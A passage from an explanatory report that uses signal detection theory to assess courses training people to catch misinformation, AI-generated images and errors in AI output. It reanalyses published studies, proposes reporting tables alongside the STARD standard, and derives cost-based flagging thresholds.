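| 60% | 40% | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

In the first row, the course improves discrimination about as much as group B's did. In the last row, people learn the same course equally well but only become more suspicious. A researcher who writes false headlines to illustrate each technique and uses plain factual reports as the true headlines will have a test like the one in the first row. A researcher who takes both true and false headlines from social media may have a test closer to the one in the third.

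This fits a result that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham mention from another of their studies, which used a larger set of true and false items that had circulated online. In that study, Bad News neither improved discrimination nor made people more suspicious. Based on the table, we would not expect suspicion to stay the same if the players had learned the signs, so the game may have taught them very little.

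The same reasoning applies to the elder-abuse course, which mainly taught people to consider the type of financial problem and the person's mental capacity. Dementia makes an older person more vulnerable to theft, but most people with dementia are not being robbed by whoever handles their money. If limited capacity was common in scenarios both with and without abuse, learning to take it seriously would have raised both hits and false alarms. Anyone planning a course can check for this problem by counting how often each warning sign appears in a sample of sound work.

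Training aimed at a narrower kind of error may avoid the problem. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* reports results for a version of the training that focused on accuracy. People who received it were slightly better than untrained people at judging false statements in favour of delaying climate action (an effect of 0.11). Equivalence tests showed no meaningful change for true statements in favour of delay, or for true or false statements in favour of action. This is the desired pattern, but the effect is small and the analysis was exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated.

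### Feedback and reminders about sound items

The clearest gains in discrimination came from adding feedback. In six experiments on inoculation games, some people played and also did exercises that gave them feedback, while others only played. Four of these experiments tested two types of exercise with Bad News and a similar game, Harmony Square. The exercises significantly improved people's ability to tell misinformation from real news compared with only playing the game, and a signal detection analysis confirmed this. Most of the improvement came from judging real news more accurately, which in reviewing would mean fewer false alarms.

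This makes sense if the games' main side effect is excess suspicion. A player who has just learned about emotional language may reject an accurate story because it sounds emotional. Without feedback, the player can't find out that this was a mistake. The comparison with the game alone is also demanding, because both groups received the same warning and the same lessons about technique.

In Wolfe's study of skin images, feedback shifted response bias but hardly changed d′, perhaps because telling a melanoma from a mole takes far more practice than a few blocks of images provide.

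An alternative is to tell people outright that a warning sign is not proof, as Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) did in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*. They used a language model and two human coders to sort the persuasion strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims into 13 groups, such as appeals to authority or fear. They then wrote a briefing that explained the strategies, how common each was and which tended to occur together. The full version added a reminder that a persuasion strategy does not by itself make a claim false.

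In a preregistered experiment, 749 American adults each got one of four briefings or none. The briefings were the strategies alone, the strategies with the reminder, the reminder alone, and a prompt to think about accuracy. People in the two strategy groups also practised spotting the strategies in three claims, with feedback. Everyone then rated how believable they found seven true claims and 13 false ones. An AI model had written all the false claims.

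| Full briefing compared with no briefing | Difference |
| --- | --- |
| Gap between mean ratings of true and false claims | +0.23 points on a 7-point scale (p = 0.39) |
| AUC | +0.04, from 0.76 to 0.80 (p = 0.047) |
| Gap for unfamiliar claims | +0.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80) |
| Gap for familiar claims | +0.04 points (−0.43 to 0.50) |

The briefing did not produce a significant average gain on the main preregistered outcome, shown in the first row. AUC is the better measure of discrimination, but it was a secondary outcome and only just reached significance. The difference between familiar and unfamiliar claims is more convincing because the researchers had planned that test and it gave a p-value of 0.0004. However, participants reported their familiarity with each topic after the briefing, which could have influenced their answers.

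The briefing did not make people more suspicious of true claims. Average belief in them was between 5.08 and 5.09 in all five groups, and Guo and colleagues' equivalence tests ruled out differences larger than 0.3 standard deviations. The result was the same for people who learned the strategies without the reminder, so the reminder does not explain it. The wording of the briefing, the practice or the choice of claims may have mattered more.

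The reminder did make a large difference to one of the language models that Guo and colleagues tested with the same briefings. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash received only the strategies, its average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, and the gap between true and false claims halved, from 0.88 to 0.44 points. With the reminder added, the gap grew to 1.96. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini improved with the strategies alone, and improved further with the reminder. These results illustrate how the same knowledge can either sharpen judgement or just increase suspicion, though they don't show how people would respond.

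Guo and colleagues also cite earlier work in which inoculation against emotionally manipulative language improved discernment only when people also got a prompt to consider accuracy. In their own experiment, the accuracy prompt alone did not help. A lesson about warning signs may therefore need something that directs attention back to whether the item is wrong.

The evidence favours reviewing courses that include practice on both sound and faulty items, with feedback that corrects false alarms as well as misses. A list of warning signs is a weaker basis for a course, particularly if the signs are common in good work. All of these studies used headlines, social-media posts, single claims or short scenarios, which people can judge in under a minute. Someone checking a long report also has to find the doubtful passage, a skill none of these courses taught.

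## Training people to judge AI output

Researchers who study how people use AI systems have their own names for the two kinds of mistake. Over-reliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting output that is right. For a reviewer whose job is to flag wrong output, over-reliance is a miss and under-reliance is a false alarm:

| | Reviewer rejects the output | Reviewer accepts the output |
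| --- | --- | --- |
| Output is wrong | Hit | Miss (over-reliance) |
| Output is right | False alarm (under-reliance) | Correct rejection |

The name of the last outcome is awkward here, because the reviewer accepts the output and rejects only the idea that it is wrong.

The over-reliance rate is 1 − H and the under-reliance rate is F. A fall in over-reliance is therefore a rise in the hit rate, and it can't show better judgement on its own. In the first example, the courses for groups A and B both halved over-reliance, from 40% to 20%, but under-reliance doubled in group A.

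A rise in over-reliance is just as ambiguous. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on whether people notice false statements from systems such as customer-service chatbots. It reports that explanations can make people rely more on an AI system's answers, whether the answers are right or wrong. In an experiment that used only wrong answers, this effect would look like worse judgement, even though the explanations may only have made people readier to accept any answer.

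### How people respond to AI advice

*Beyond AI advice* applies signal detection theory to ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting manipulated videos. Its hits are right advice accepted, and its false alarms are wrong advice accepted. It counts only the cases where the person's own answer differed from the AI system's. In those cases people switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. From these averages:

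d′ = z(0.34) − z(0.20) = −0.41 + 0.84 = 0.43

c = −½(−0.41 − 0.84) = 0.63

The positive c means people leaned towards keeping their own answer. In this report's terms, they rejected 80% of the wrong advice and 66% of the right advice, which gives the same d′ but a c of −0.63.

The people in these datasets dismissed good advice nearly as often as bad, so their over-reliance rate of 20% doesn't show that they were careful. When they disagreed with the AI, it was right about 62% of the time and their final answers were right about 52% of the time, so they would have done better by always switching to the AI's answer.

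Whether a course should try to change response bias or discrimination depends on the task. In one dataset, people judging whether hotel reviews were genuine were right 51% of the time on their own, while the AI was right 87% of the time. They would have done much better by accepting more advice, even with no gain in discrimination. In another dataset, people and the AI judged whether book reviews were positive or negative, and both were right more than 80% of the time. Response bias was already close to neutral, so a large improvement would have required better discrimination.

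The choice of cases also affects the result. The AI was wrong in 23% of all cases, and in nearly half of those the person had independently reached the same wrong answer. If people keep an answer that the AI agrees with, as the paper's own model assumes, we can estimate the rates for all outputs:

| Outputs counted | Wrong outputs rejected | Right outputs rejected | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
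| Only those the person first disagreed with | 80% | 66% | 0.43 | −0.63 |
| All | 45% | 18% | 0.79 | 0.52 |

The second row is a rough calculation from averages, but the difference is large: over-reliance is 20% in the first row and 55% in the second. The same people lean towards rejecting AI output by the first count and towards accepting it by the second. Before comparing over-reliance rates from two studies, it is worth checking whether both counted the errors that people shared with the AI.

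### Analysts trained to recognise AI-generated images

Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, tested a 30-minute course on 32 US government intelligence analysts. Each analyst judged whether 40 images were real or AI-generated, took the course, and then judged 40 different images. The images came from a pool of 50 AI-generated images and 47 photographs, nearly all in pairs with similar content. The researchers split the images into two sets and randomized which set each analyst saw first.

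An expert taught the course remotely, using slides with 50 AI-generated images and 7 real ones. The course covered five kinds of telltale fault: impossible anatomy, such as malformed hands; an artificial style, such as waxy skin; objects that couldn't work; violations of physics, such as inconsistent shadows; and scenes that made no cultural or historical sense. The real images contained faults from ordinary photography, such as compression marks, to teach the analysts that a flaw doesn't prove an image is AI-generated.

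Discrimination improved, with d′ up by 0.36 (p = 0.003). The criterion moved by −0.12, slightly towards calling images AI-generated, but not significantly (p = 0.23).

Kamali and colleagues give more prominence to a different result. They report that accuracy rose by 9 percentage points, mainly because accuracy on real images rose by 14 points. That would mean far fewer false alarms. However, the model they describe doesn't measure the effect of training with the term they use for it. Their published coefficients imply these accuracy scores:

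| | Before training | After training | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Analysts who saw set A first | 72% (set A) | 73% (set B) | 1 point |
| Analysts who saw set B first | 68% (set B) | 78% (set A) | 10 points |

The reported 9 points is the difference between the two gains. As in the earlier example of counterbalancing, that difference shows that one set was easier than the other. The average of the two gains, 5.5 points, estimates the effect of the course. Kamali and colleagues also report each analyst's change in accuracy, grouped by experience in digital forensics. The three groups were similar in size, and their gains of 9.2, 5.4 and 2.0 points also average 5.5.

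The same correction changes the result for each kind of image. Averaged over the two orders, the hit rate rose from about 77.5% to 85.5%, and the false-alarm rate fell from about 36% to 33%. These rates give a rise in d′ of 0.38 and a criterion shift of −0.11, very close to the reported values. The paper instead reports a 14-point fall in false alarms and a 4-point rise in hits, which would have raised the criterion.

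The signal detection results are sound because Kamali and colleagues averaged them over both orders, which cancels the difference between the sets. The overall gain in accuracy is also sound, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 9 points. Most of that gain came from catching more AI-generated images, although they attribute it to fewer mistakes about real ones.

### What the non-significant criterion shift rules out

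Response bias may have changed despite the p-value of 0.23. If that value came from a paired t-test, the 95% interval for the change in c runs from about −0.32 to +0.08. The interval excludes a shift as large as group A's (−0.59) but includes one of −0.30, which would have raised hits from 77.5% to about 85% and false alarms from 36% to about 48% without any learning.

The false-alarm rate is more informative here. It fell by 3 points, with an approximate 95% interval from a 10-point fall to a 4-point rise, so a 12-point rise is very unlikely. Since hits rose and false alarms probably did not rise by much, greater suspicion can't explain the improvement.

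Even the small negative shift in c is not evidence of suspicion. If the course had changed only how the error items looked, as in group B's case, c would have fallen by half the gain in d′, or 0.18, but it fell by only 0.12.

The photographs with ordinary flaws may have kept the course from making people suspicious of everything, a possible effect of showing them seven times as many AI-generated images as real ones. The experiment did not test this explanation, because it did not include a course without those photographs.

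The study had no untrained group, so part of the gain could have come from practice on the first 40 images. Five of the test images also appeared in the slides. Kamali and colleagues found a similar effect without those images, but they used the same misleading term for that check. The second test immediately followed the course, so the study doesn't show how long the improvement lasts. The analysts rated their confidence in every answer, which would make it possible to calculate d_a and check whether the equal-variance model fits.

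### AI-generated faces

Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, report a seemingly different pattern. Their participants saw 80 photographs of faces and 80 faces made by StyleGAN3, an image generator, and had ten seconds to call each one "real" or "not real". Some were super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, and others were ordinary volunteers.

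The training took about five minutes. Participants saw six AI-generated faces with the faults pointed out, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth, then judged ten practice faces with feedback. The false-alarm rates in this table are estimates from the average d′ and c:

| | H | d′ | c | Estimated F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Super-recognisers, untrained | 41% | 0.02 | 0.32 | 37% |
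| Super-recognisers, trained | 64% | 0.74 | −0.02 | 36% |
| Ordinary volunteers, untrained | 31% | −0.49 | 0.34 | 46% |
| Ordinary volunteers, trained | 51% | −0.07 | 0.00 | 51% |

Trained participants had a higher d′ and called significantly fewer faces real. The criterion was about 0.34 lower with training in both groups, nearly three times the analysts' shift.

For the super-recognisers, though, better detection again explains this shift. Half the difference in their d′ is 0.36, so we'd expect a lower c even if they had kept the same threshold for real faces. They called fewer faces real because they caught more of the AI-generated ones, and their false-alarm rate hardly differed. The trained volunteers seem to have been somewhat more suspicious as well, with an estimated five more false alarms per 100 real faces.

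The volunteers' negative d′ before training means they did worse than chance, because the AI-generated faces looked more real to them than the photographs did. Training only brought them up to chance, so they still couldn't tell the two kinds of face apart, even though their gain in d′ was statistically significant and more than half as large as the super-recognisers'. A report of a training gain should therefore include the level people reached after training.

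Gray and colleagues also gave new participants a side-by-side test, which removes the effect of response bias. Super-recognisers picked correctly 54% of the time without training and 64% with it, while the volunteers scored 42% and 48%. These results are good evidence of a real difference in discrimination, although the differences in d′ were about half as large as in the one-face test.

The main weakness is that Gray and colleagues recruited the trained and untrained participants separately instead of assigning people at random. Trained participants also spent nearly twice as long on each face in the one-face test. They may have been applying the lesson, or the warning that computers leave telltale signs may have made them look harder. A group told only to be more suspicious would have helped separate these explanations.

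Other face-training studies have found more false alarms after training. Kamali and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen, Seo and colleagues (2025) in which training raised accuracy on AI-generated faces by nearly 20 points and lowered it on real faces by 5. They rightly describe the lower accuracy on real faces as a drawback of the training, but discrimination could still have improved. For example, a course that raised hits from 50% to 70% and false alarms from 30% to 35% would raise d′ by about 0.38.

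### Recognising AI output and finding its errors

The analysts and the super-recognisers had to decide where an image came from, such as whether a face was AI-generated. A reviewer of AI output usually knows the source already and has to decide whether the output is correct.

The skills of recognizing AI output and finding errors in it overlap when the sign of AI origin is itself an error. Someone who has learned to notice illegible lettering or a chair with no legs could use that skill to check pictures for a brochure. But many signs of AI origin are unrelated to correctness. If a chatbot wrote every item under review, for example, its typical phrasing will be as common in sound answers as in faulty ones, so learning to distrust that phrasing would make reviewers more suspicious without helping them tell the two apart.

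We therefore can't infer from the gains in the image studies how well a similar course would teach people to find a wrong date, a fabricated source or a bug.

### Teaching people where a language model fails

A course on errors in content can teach people which tasks an AI system handles badly. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) studied this approach with large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*. They started from a result by Mozannar and colleagues (2023), who had taught people the strengths and weaknesses of GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model. People who then answered exam questions with the model's help were no more accurate than before.

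Stringham and colleagues argue that accuracy was the wrong measure. Someone may correctly distrust the model on a question but still answer it incorrectly because they don't know the answer either. The group proposes measuring whether people can predict, before seeing an answer, that the model is likely to fail.

They tried this measure with 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends. For each of 20 multiple-choice questions, participants said whether they would use the AI, would not use it, or were uncertain. They then learned the same descriptions that Mozannar and colleagues used, and answered the same 20 questions again. Scores rose for 18 of the 20 people (p = 0.0009), with a large effect size of 0.88.

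The score does take correct output into account, because people lose credit if they avoid the model on topics where the lesson describes it as strong. But it combines both kinds of question into one percentage, so there is no false-alarm rate and no way to calculate d′. The results for individual subjects suggest that the lesson caused mistakes in both directions:

| Subject | Score before | Score after | What happened |
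| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% | People learned that the model is weak at calculation |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% | Predictions of failure dropped from 16 to 3, so people missed more failures |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% | Predictions of success dropped from 7 to 2, so people rejected the model where they should have used it |

Stringham and colleagues suggest that people matched questions to the wrong descriptions. For example, the lesson described the model as good at sociology, and people may have assumed that moral scenarios were similar.

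The test's design may also explain much of the overall gain. Five questions fitted none of the descriptions, so the right answer was "uncertain". The average score on these questions rose from 0% to 63%. Before the lesson, nobody could have known which descriptions it would contain, so a score of zero is weak evidence about their judgement. If these five made up a quarter of the 20 questions, they added about 16 points to the average score. The average gain was 20 points among people without graduate-level training in computer science and 11 points among the others, so the five questions could account for most of the improvement. There was also no untrained group for comparison, and everyone had seen the questions before.

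Still, the idea is promising, and signal detection theory shows how it could work. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 calculations, half of them wrong, and 1,000 historical facts, a tenth of them wrong. At first, the reviewer catches 60% of errors of either kind, with a false-alarm rate of 20%. They then learn that the model often fails at calculation and rarely at history, so they flag calculations more freely and historical facts more cautiously:

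| | H | F | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the lesson, both kinds | 60% | 20% | 1.09 |
| After, calculations | 80% | 40% | 1.09 |
| After, historical facts | 43% | 10% | 1.09 |
| After, both kinds together | 74% | 21% | 1.45 |

The reviewer is no better at recognising a wrong calculation or a wrong date, but catches 14 more errors in every 100 with almost no change in the overall false-alarm rate. The benefit is real, because knowing where errors are common is useful evidence. But it would disappear if the reviewer checked only calculations, and it could reverse with a new model that is good at arithmetic and bad at dates. An analyst should therefore calculate d′ for each kind of item as well as for the whole test.

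Failure patterns differ between models. Stringham and colleagues looked for types of school mathematics problem on which at least a third of a model's answers were wrong. They found five for GPT-3.5-turbo and only one for the later GPT-4o. A course of this kind would need regular updates, and the trainer would first have to discover the new patterns. The automatic method that produced the descriptions in the user study did this only moderately well. Its average scores for matching known patterns were at most 3.25 out of 5.

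Specific lessons seem more useful than general warnings. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another experiment, Cabrera and colleagues found that describing where an AI system tended to fail helped people use it more appropriately in three kinds of task.

### Tests that score only planted errors

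In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied a situation closer to everyday chatbot use. They did not train anyone, but a trainer might want to borrow their scoring method. They asked 77 people to use a chatbot to rank items for survival in an emergency, summarise an article and plan a trip. The researchers had planted plausible false information in the chatbot's answers, and measured over-reliance by how far that information influenced people's final work.

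The researchers also recorded clicks, scrolling and typing. People with high over-reliance often skipped the task description, copied whole sections of the chatbot's answers and returned to the chatbot repeatedly. Some asked follow-up questions because they had doubts, then accepted the false information anyway. People with low over-reliance read the task carefully at the start, edited what they pasted, and worked more independently after checking an answer.

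This definition of over-reliance doesn't count correct information that people rejected, so someone who ignored the chatbot completely would show no over-reliance. Copying whole sections also carries over correct information along with the false, so it may be a sign of heavy reliance in general rather than poor judgement. Liu and colleagues told participants to use the chatbot and warned that they might be paid less if they did not take the experiment seriously, which could have made them more willing to accept the chatbot's answers.

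If this score fell after a course, people might simply have become less inclined to use the chatbot.

The studies in this section differ in how they treat output that is correct, or images that are real:

| Study | Training | What people judged | How correct or real items enter the results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kamali and colleagues | 30 minutes | Whether an image is AI-generated | Separately, as false alarms |
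| Gray and colleagues | 5 minutes | Whether a face is AI-generated | Separately, as false alarms |
| *Beyond AI advice* | None | Whether to accept AI advice | Separately, as right advice accepted |
| Stringham and colleagues | Descriptions and practice | Whether a model is likely to fail | Combined with failures in one score |
| Liu and colleagues | None | A chatbot's answers during a task | Outside the definition of over-reliance |

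Both training studies that report false-alarm rates are about identifying where an image came from. Neither of the two studies of errors in a language model's answers reports both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, which are needed to distinguish better judgement from greater suspicion.

The wider research on reliance has a similar gap. Blanchard and colleagues list the outcomes of 18 studies, but name discrimination and response bias for only one, an experiment by Pak and colleagues. In that experiment, people took a difficult quiz with a chatbot that gave both correct and false answers. Several of the other studies measured the accuracy of people's decisions or how appropriately they relied on the AI. These measures take correct output into account, but a single accuracy score has the problems described earlier. Most of the 18 studies also tested warnings, sources and other features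 of the chatbot's answers, so they provide little evidence about training.

Counting false alarms in an open-ended task like trip planning takes some care, because a person who leaves a correct suggestion out of an itinerary doesn't necessarily think it's wrong. They may not have room for it, or may prefer a different museum. A trainer could instead ask people to mark the false statements in the chatbot's finished answers, and score the marks as for any other long document.

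## Reporting a gain and weighing its cost

Many of the doubts about the studies above come from missing numbers, such as an unpublished false-alarm rate or an unmeasured change in an untrained group. A report can prevent most of these doubts by including two short tables and a list of details. The results below are invented and describe 40 trained and 40 untrained reviewers, who each judged 40 error items and 40 clean items per test.

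| | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | H | F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained, first test | 960 | 640 | 320 | 1,280 | 60% | 20% |
| Trained, second test | 1,280 | 320 | 400 | 1,200 | 80% | 25% |
| Untrained, first test | 976 | 624 | 336 | 1,264 | 61% | 21% |
| Untrained, second test | 992 | 608 | 320 | 1,280 | 62% | 20% |

The second table gives the measures calculated from each reviewer's answers, with 95% intervals in brackets:

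| | d′ | c | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained, first test | 1.16 (1.00 to 1.32) | 0.31 (0.20 to 0.42) | 0.79 |
| Trained, second test | 1.61 (1.45 to 1.77) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) | 0.87 |
| Untrained, first test | 1.15 (0.99 to 1.31) | 0.28 (0.17 to 0.39) | 0.79 |
| Untrained, second test | 1.22 (1.06 to 1.38) | 0.28 (0.17 to 0.39) | 0.81 |
| Change, trained | 0.45 (0.28 to 0.62) | −0.40 (−0.51 to −0.29) | 0.08 |
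| Change, untrained | 0.07 (−0.10 to 0.24) | 0.00 (−0.11 to 0.11) | 0.02 |
| Effect of the course | 0.38 (0.15 to 0.61) | −0.40 (−0.55 to −0.25) | 0.06 |

The last row is the trained group's change minus the untrained group's. Readers also need to know how the study produced these numbers:

| Detail | Example entry |
| --- | --- |
| Items | One-page AI-written summaries, one verdict each |
| Groups | Random assignment; the untrained group read the same practice summaries without teaching |
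| Order | Two sets of items; half of each group took each set first |
| Error rate in the tests | 50%, not announced |
| Error rate in the course | 60%, with feedback on every answer |
| Correction | Log-linear, for every reviewer |
| Averaging | d′, c and AUC calculated for each reviewer, then averaged |
| Smallest gain worth having | 0.2 in d′, chosen before the study |

Other people can use the counts to check the analysis or try a different measure. The counts won't reproduce the d′ column exactly, because pooling lowers d′ when reviewers differ in how freely they flag. For example, the totals for the trained group's first test give 1.09 instead of 1.16. A file with each reviewer's four counts would solve this. If reviewers rated their confidence, the report should also plot the ROC curve for each group on each test and give its slope.

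### Wording the claim

This table shows the three possible outcomes of such a study. The intervals are for the effect of the course on d′, and in all three cases the trained reviewers also flagged more readily.

| Result | Effect on d′ | What the report can say |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discrimination rose | 0.38 (0.15 to 0.61) | "The course made reviewers better at telling faulty summaries from sound ones. It also made them flag more freely." |
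| Only response bias moved | 0.02 (−0.10 to 0.14) | "Trained reviewers caught more errors because they flagged more of everything. Any gain in telling faulty summaries from sound ones was too small to be worth having." |
| The data cannot tell | 0.15 (−0.08 to 0.38) | "Trained reviewers caught more errors and raised more false alarms. We don't know whether they also became better at telling faulty summaries from sound ones." |

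Neither of the last two gains is statistically significant, but only the second row's interval rules out a gain of 0.2, the smallest worth having. With tests of this length, an interval that narrow would take about 145 reviewers in each group, so most small studies that find "no significant change in d′" can support only the third statement.

When discrimination and response bias both change, readers will want to know how much each contributed to the gain. If the trained group had kept its original d′ of 1.09 (calculated from the totals) but flagged 25% of clean items, it would have caught about 66% of errors. Freer flagging alone therefore accounts for about 6 of the 20 extra errors caught per 100, and better discrimination accounts for the other 14.

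If the test had no clean items, or the paper gives only one score that can't be broken down into both rates, the evidence supports only a narrower claim: "Trained reviewers caught 20 more errors in every 100. We did not measure whether they also flagged more sound work." Some common phrases are too strong. "Improved detection" could describe any of the three results, and "lowered their threshold" gives a cause that can't be established from a lower c.

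### Comparison with the STARD standard

Medicine has had a reporting standard for a similar kind of study since 2003. STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy) covers studies that compare a medical test's results with the best available evidence of who has the disease. Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015), in *STARD 2015*, set out the current list of 30 items. In a study of training, the reviewer takes the place of the medical test and the list of known errors takes the place of the evidence about disease. Several items carry over directly:

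| STARD asks for | In a study of reviewers |
| --- | --- |
| A cross-tabulation of test results against the truth | The four counts |
| Estimates of accuracy with their precision | H, F and d′ with intervals |
| Cut-offs, and whether the researchers chose them in advance | How ratings became flags |
| The severity of disease, and what the healthy patients had instead | How hard the errors were, and what the clean items looked like |
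| Whether those who decided the truth knew the test results | Whether the judges of disputed marks knew who was trained |
| Hypotheses and the test's intended use | The smallest useful gain, and the work the course prepares people for |

The item about cut-offs would have helped in the elder-abuse study, where the cut-off for "at risk" appears to have risen with the students' own ratings. Bossuyt and colleagues explain that the item on hypotheses is there because a study without a specific hypothesis invites "spin" in its conclusions. A trainer who has not stated the smallest gain that would be useful can present almost any result as a success.

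STARD asks for at least one measure of accuracy, such as sensitivity and specificity (H and 1 − F in the terms used here) or the AUC, but it doesn't require a measure of response bias. If a report gives the four counts but not c, readers have to calculate c themselves. STARD also has no items for a course, a control group or a change between two tests. The EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles* lists a separate guideline, CONSORT, for randomised trials. A randomised study of training should draw on both STARD and CONSORT. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) has 18 new or modified items, but it is for studies in which an AI system makes the diagnosis.

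A checklist doesn't guarantee complete reports. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* found that 74 studies of emergency ultrasound reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis*, a review, found that many studies gave too few figures to rebuild the four counts. A study can report every item and still have a poor design, and the EQUATOR Network warns against using the checklist to judge quality.

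### When flagging more is what the employer wants

An employer such as a hospital or an aircraft manufacturer may reasonably want more suspicious reviewers if they catch more errors, whatever happened to their d′. Whether the employer benefits overall depends on how common errors are in real work and how serious each kind of mistake is.

Suppose the reviewers from the first example check 1,000 AI outputs, of which 50 contain an error. If they flag at the same rates as on the test, the results are:

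| | Errors caught, of 50 | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 30 | 190 | 14% |
| Group A, after | 40 | 380 | 10% |
| Group B, after | 40 | 190 | 17% |

On the test, group A caught more errors but raised equally many extra false flags. With 19 sound outputs for every faulty one, the same change yields 10 more errors caught and 190 more false flags, or 19 false flags for each further error caught. It is therefore worthwhile only if a miss does more than 19 times as much harm as a false flag. If checking a false flag takes ten minutes, a missed error has to waste more than three hours.

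Here, the cost of a miss is how much worse it is to let an error through than to catch it, and the cost of a false flag is the time and trouble it wastes. The next table shows the total of both, with the cost of one false flag as the unit. It includes two options that need no reviewers: accepting every output, and treating every output as flagged.

| Cost of a miss | Accept everything | Before training | Group A | Group B | Flag everything |
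| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 250 | 290 | 430 | 240 | 950 |
| 10 | 500 | 390 | 480 | 290 | 950 |
| 19 | 950 | 570 | 570 | 380 | 950 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 1,190 | 880 | 690 | 950 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 2,190 | 1,380 | 1,190 | 950 |

Group A's course does harm in the first two rows and helps in the last two. Even where it helps, other options that don't improve discrimination are better unless a miss is between 19 and 57 times as bad as a false flag. Above 57, flagging everything is better. Group B's course helps in every row.

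Group B's employer can also choose how to use the gain, which a change in response bias would not allow. Its reviewers could catch more errors, or they could raise their threshold and still catch 30, with about 73 false flags instead of 190. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) describes this choice for radiologists who read mammograms better with a checklist and a statistical aid. In 1,000 cases at a referral hospital, they could have used the gain to find 42 more cancers or to raise 82 fewer false alarms.

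These calculations leave out the effect of false flags on the people who receive them. Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, cite research on automatic alarms in which people responded more slowly and less often when few alarms were right. Authors who find that nine in ten of a reviewer's flags are wrong may likewise stop taking the flags seriously, in which case some of group A's extra catches would have no effect.

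The employer should also measure the rates at work before relying on the table, since reviewers usually flag less when errors are rare.

### The best threshold

Group A raised an average of 19 extra false flags for each further error it caught, but this ratio rises as reviewers lower their threshold. The first extra items they flag are the most suspicious of those they used to pass, so more of them are faulty. Under the equal-variance model, catching one more error adds about 14 false flags at the old threshold and about 26 at the new one. An employer willing to accept up to 19 should have wanted the reviewers to stop halfway between the two thresholds.

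The right stopping point follows from what a reviewer knows about a single item. Before the reviewer looks, the odds that the item is faulty are p/(1 − p), or 1 to 19 when 5% of items contain errors. The item then makes some impression, which is more typical of error items or of clean ones. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the height of the error curve at that impression divided by the height of the clean curve. Multiplying the two gives the odds after looking:

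odds that the item is faulty = likelihood ratio × p/(1 − p)

Passing the item risks the cost of a miss, and flagging it risks the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

probability faulty × cost of a miss > probability sound × cost of a false alarm

which is the same as saying that the odds exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. Substituting the first formula gives the rule: flag when

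likelihood ratio > [(1 − p)/p] × [cost of a false alarm/cost of a miss]

Swets and colleagues give the same rule in terms of benefits as well as costs, and credit its derivation to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox's 1954 work on radar. They write the right-hand side as the ratio of the two base rates multiplied by

(benefit of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm)/(benefit of a hit + cost of a miss)

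This matches the simpler version if each cost already includes the benefit lost by deciding wrongly. In their examples, the cut-off is ½ if both kinds of item are equally common and being right about faulty ones matters twice as much as being right about the others. It is 2 if a third of items are faulty and both kinds matter equally. The cut-off is also the slope of the ROC curve at the best point, so it can be read off a plotted curve.

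Under the equal-variance model, the best criterion is the natural logarithm of this cut-off divided by d′. The earlier formula for the most accurate criterion is the special case in which both mistakes cost the same. For 1,000 outputs with 50 errors, the rule gives these results, with costs rounded to the nearest 10:

| Cost of a miss | Likelihood ratio needed | Best c if d′ is 1.09 | Errors caught | False flags | Total cost | Lowest cost if d′ is 1.68 |
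| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 3.8 | 1.22 | 13 | 37 | 220 | 170 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.59 | 24 | 122 | 380 | 270 |
| 19 | 1 | 0.00 | 35 | 277 | 550 | 380 |
| 50 | 0.38 | −0.88 | 46 | 600 | 790 | 570 |
| 100 | 0.19 | −1.52 | 49 | 792 | 890 | 700 |

When a miss costs 100 times as much as a false flag, untrained reviewers at the best threshold cost 890. Group B's reviewers, who discriminate better but kept their old threshold for clean items, cost 1,190. A badly placed threshold can therefore add more cost than a good course saves. Better discrimination still helps at every cost ratio, as the last column shows, and an employer can combine it with a well-placed threshold.

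Swets and colleagues found that organisations rarely calculate a threshold like this. Manufacturers set the cut-offs for early HIV blood tests when the tests were used to screen donated blood, and left them unchanged when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people. The same cut-offs applied to groups with infection rates from 30 to 45,000 per 100,000 people. If costs stayed constant, that difference alone would move the best likelihood ratio from about 3,000 to nearly 1.

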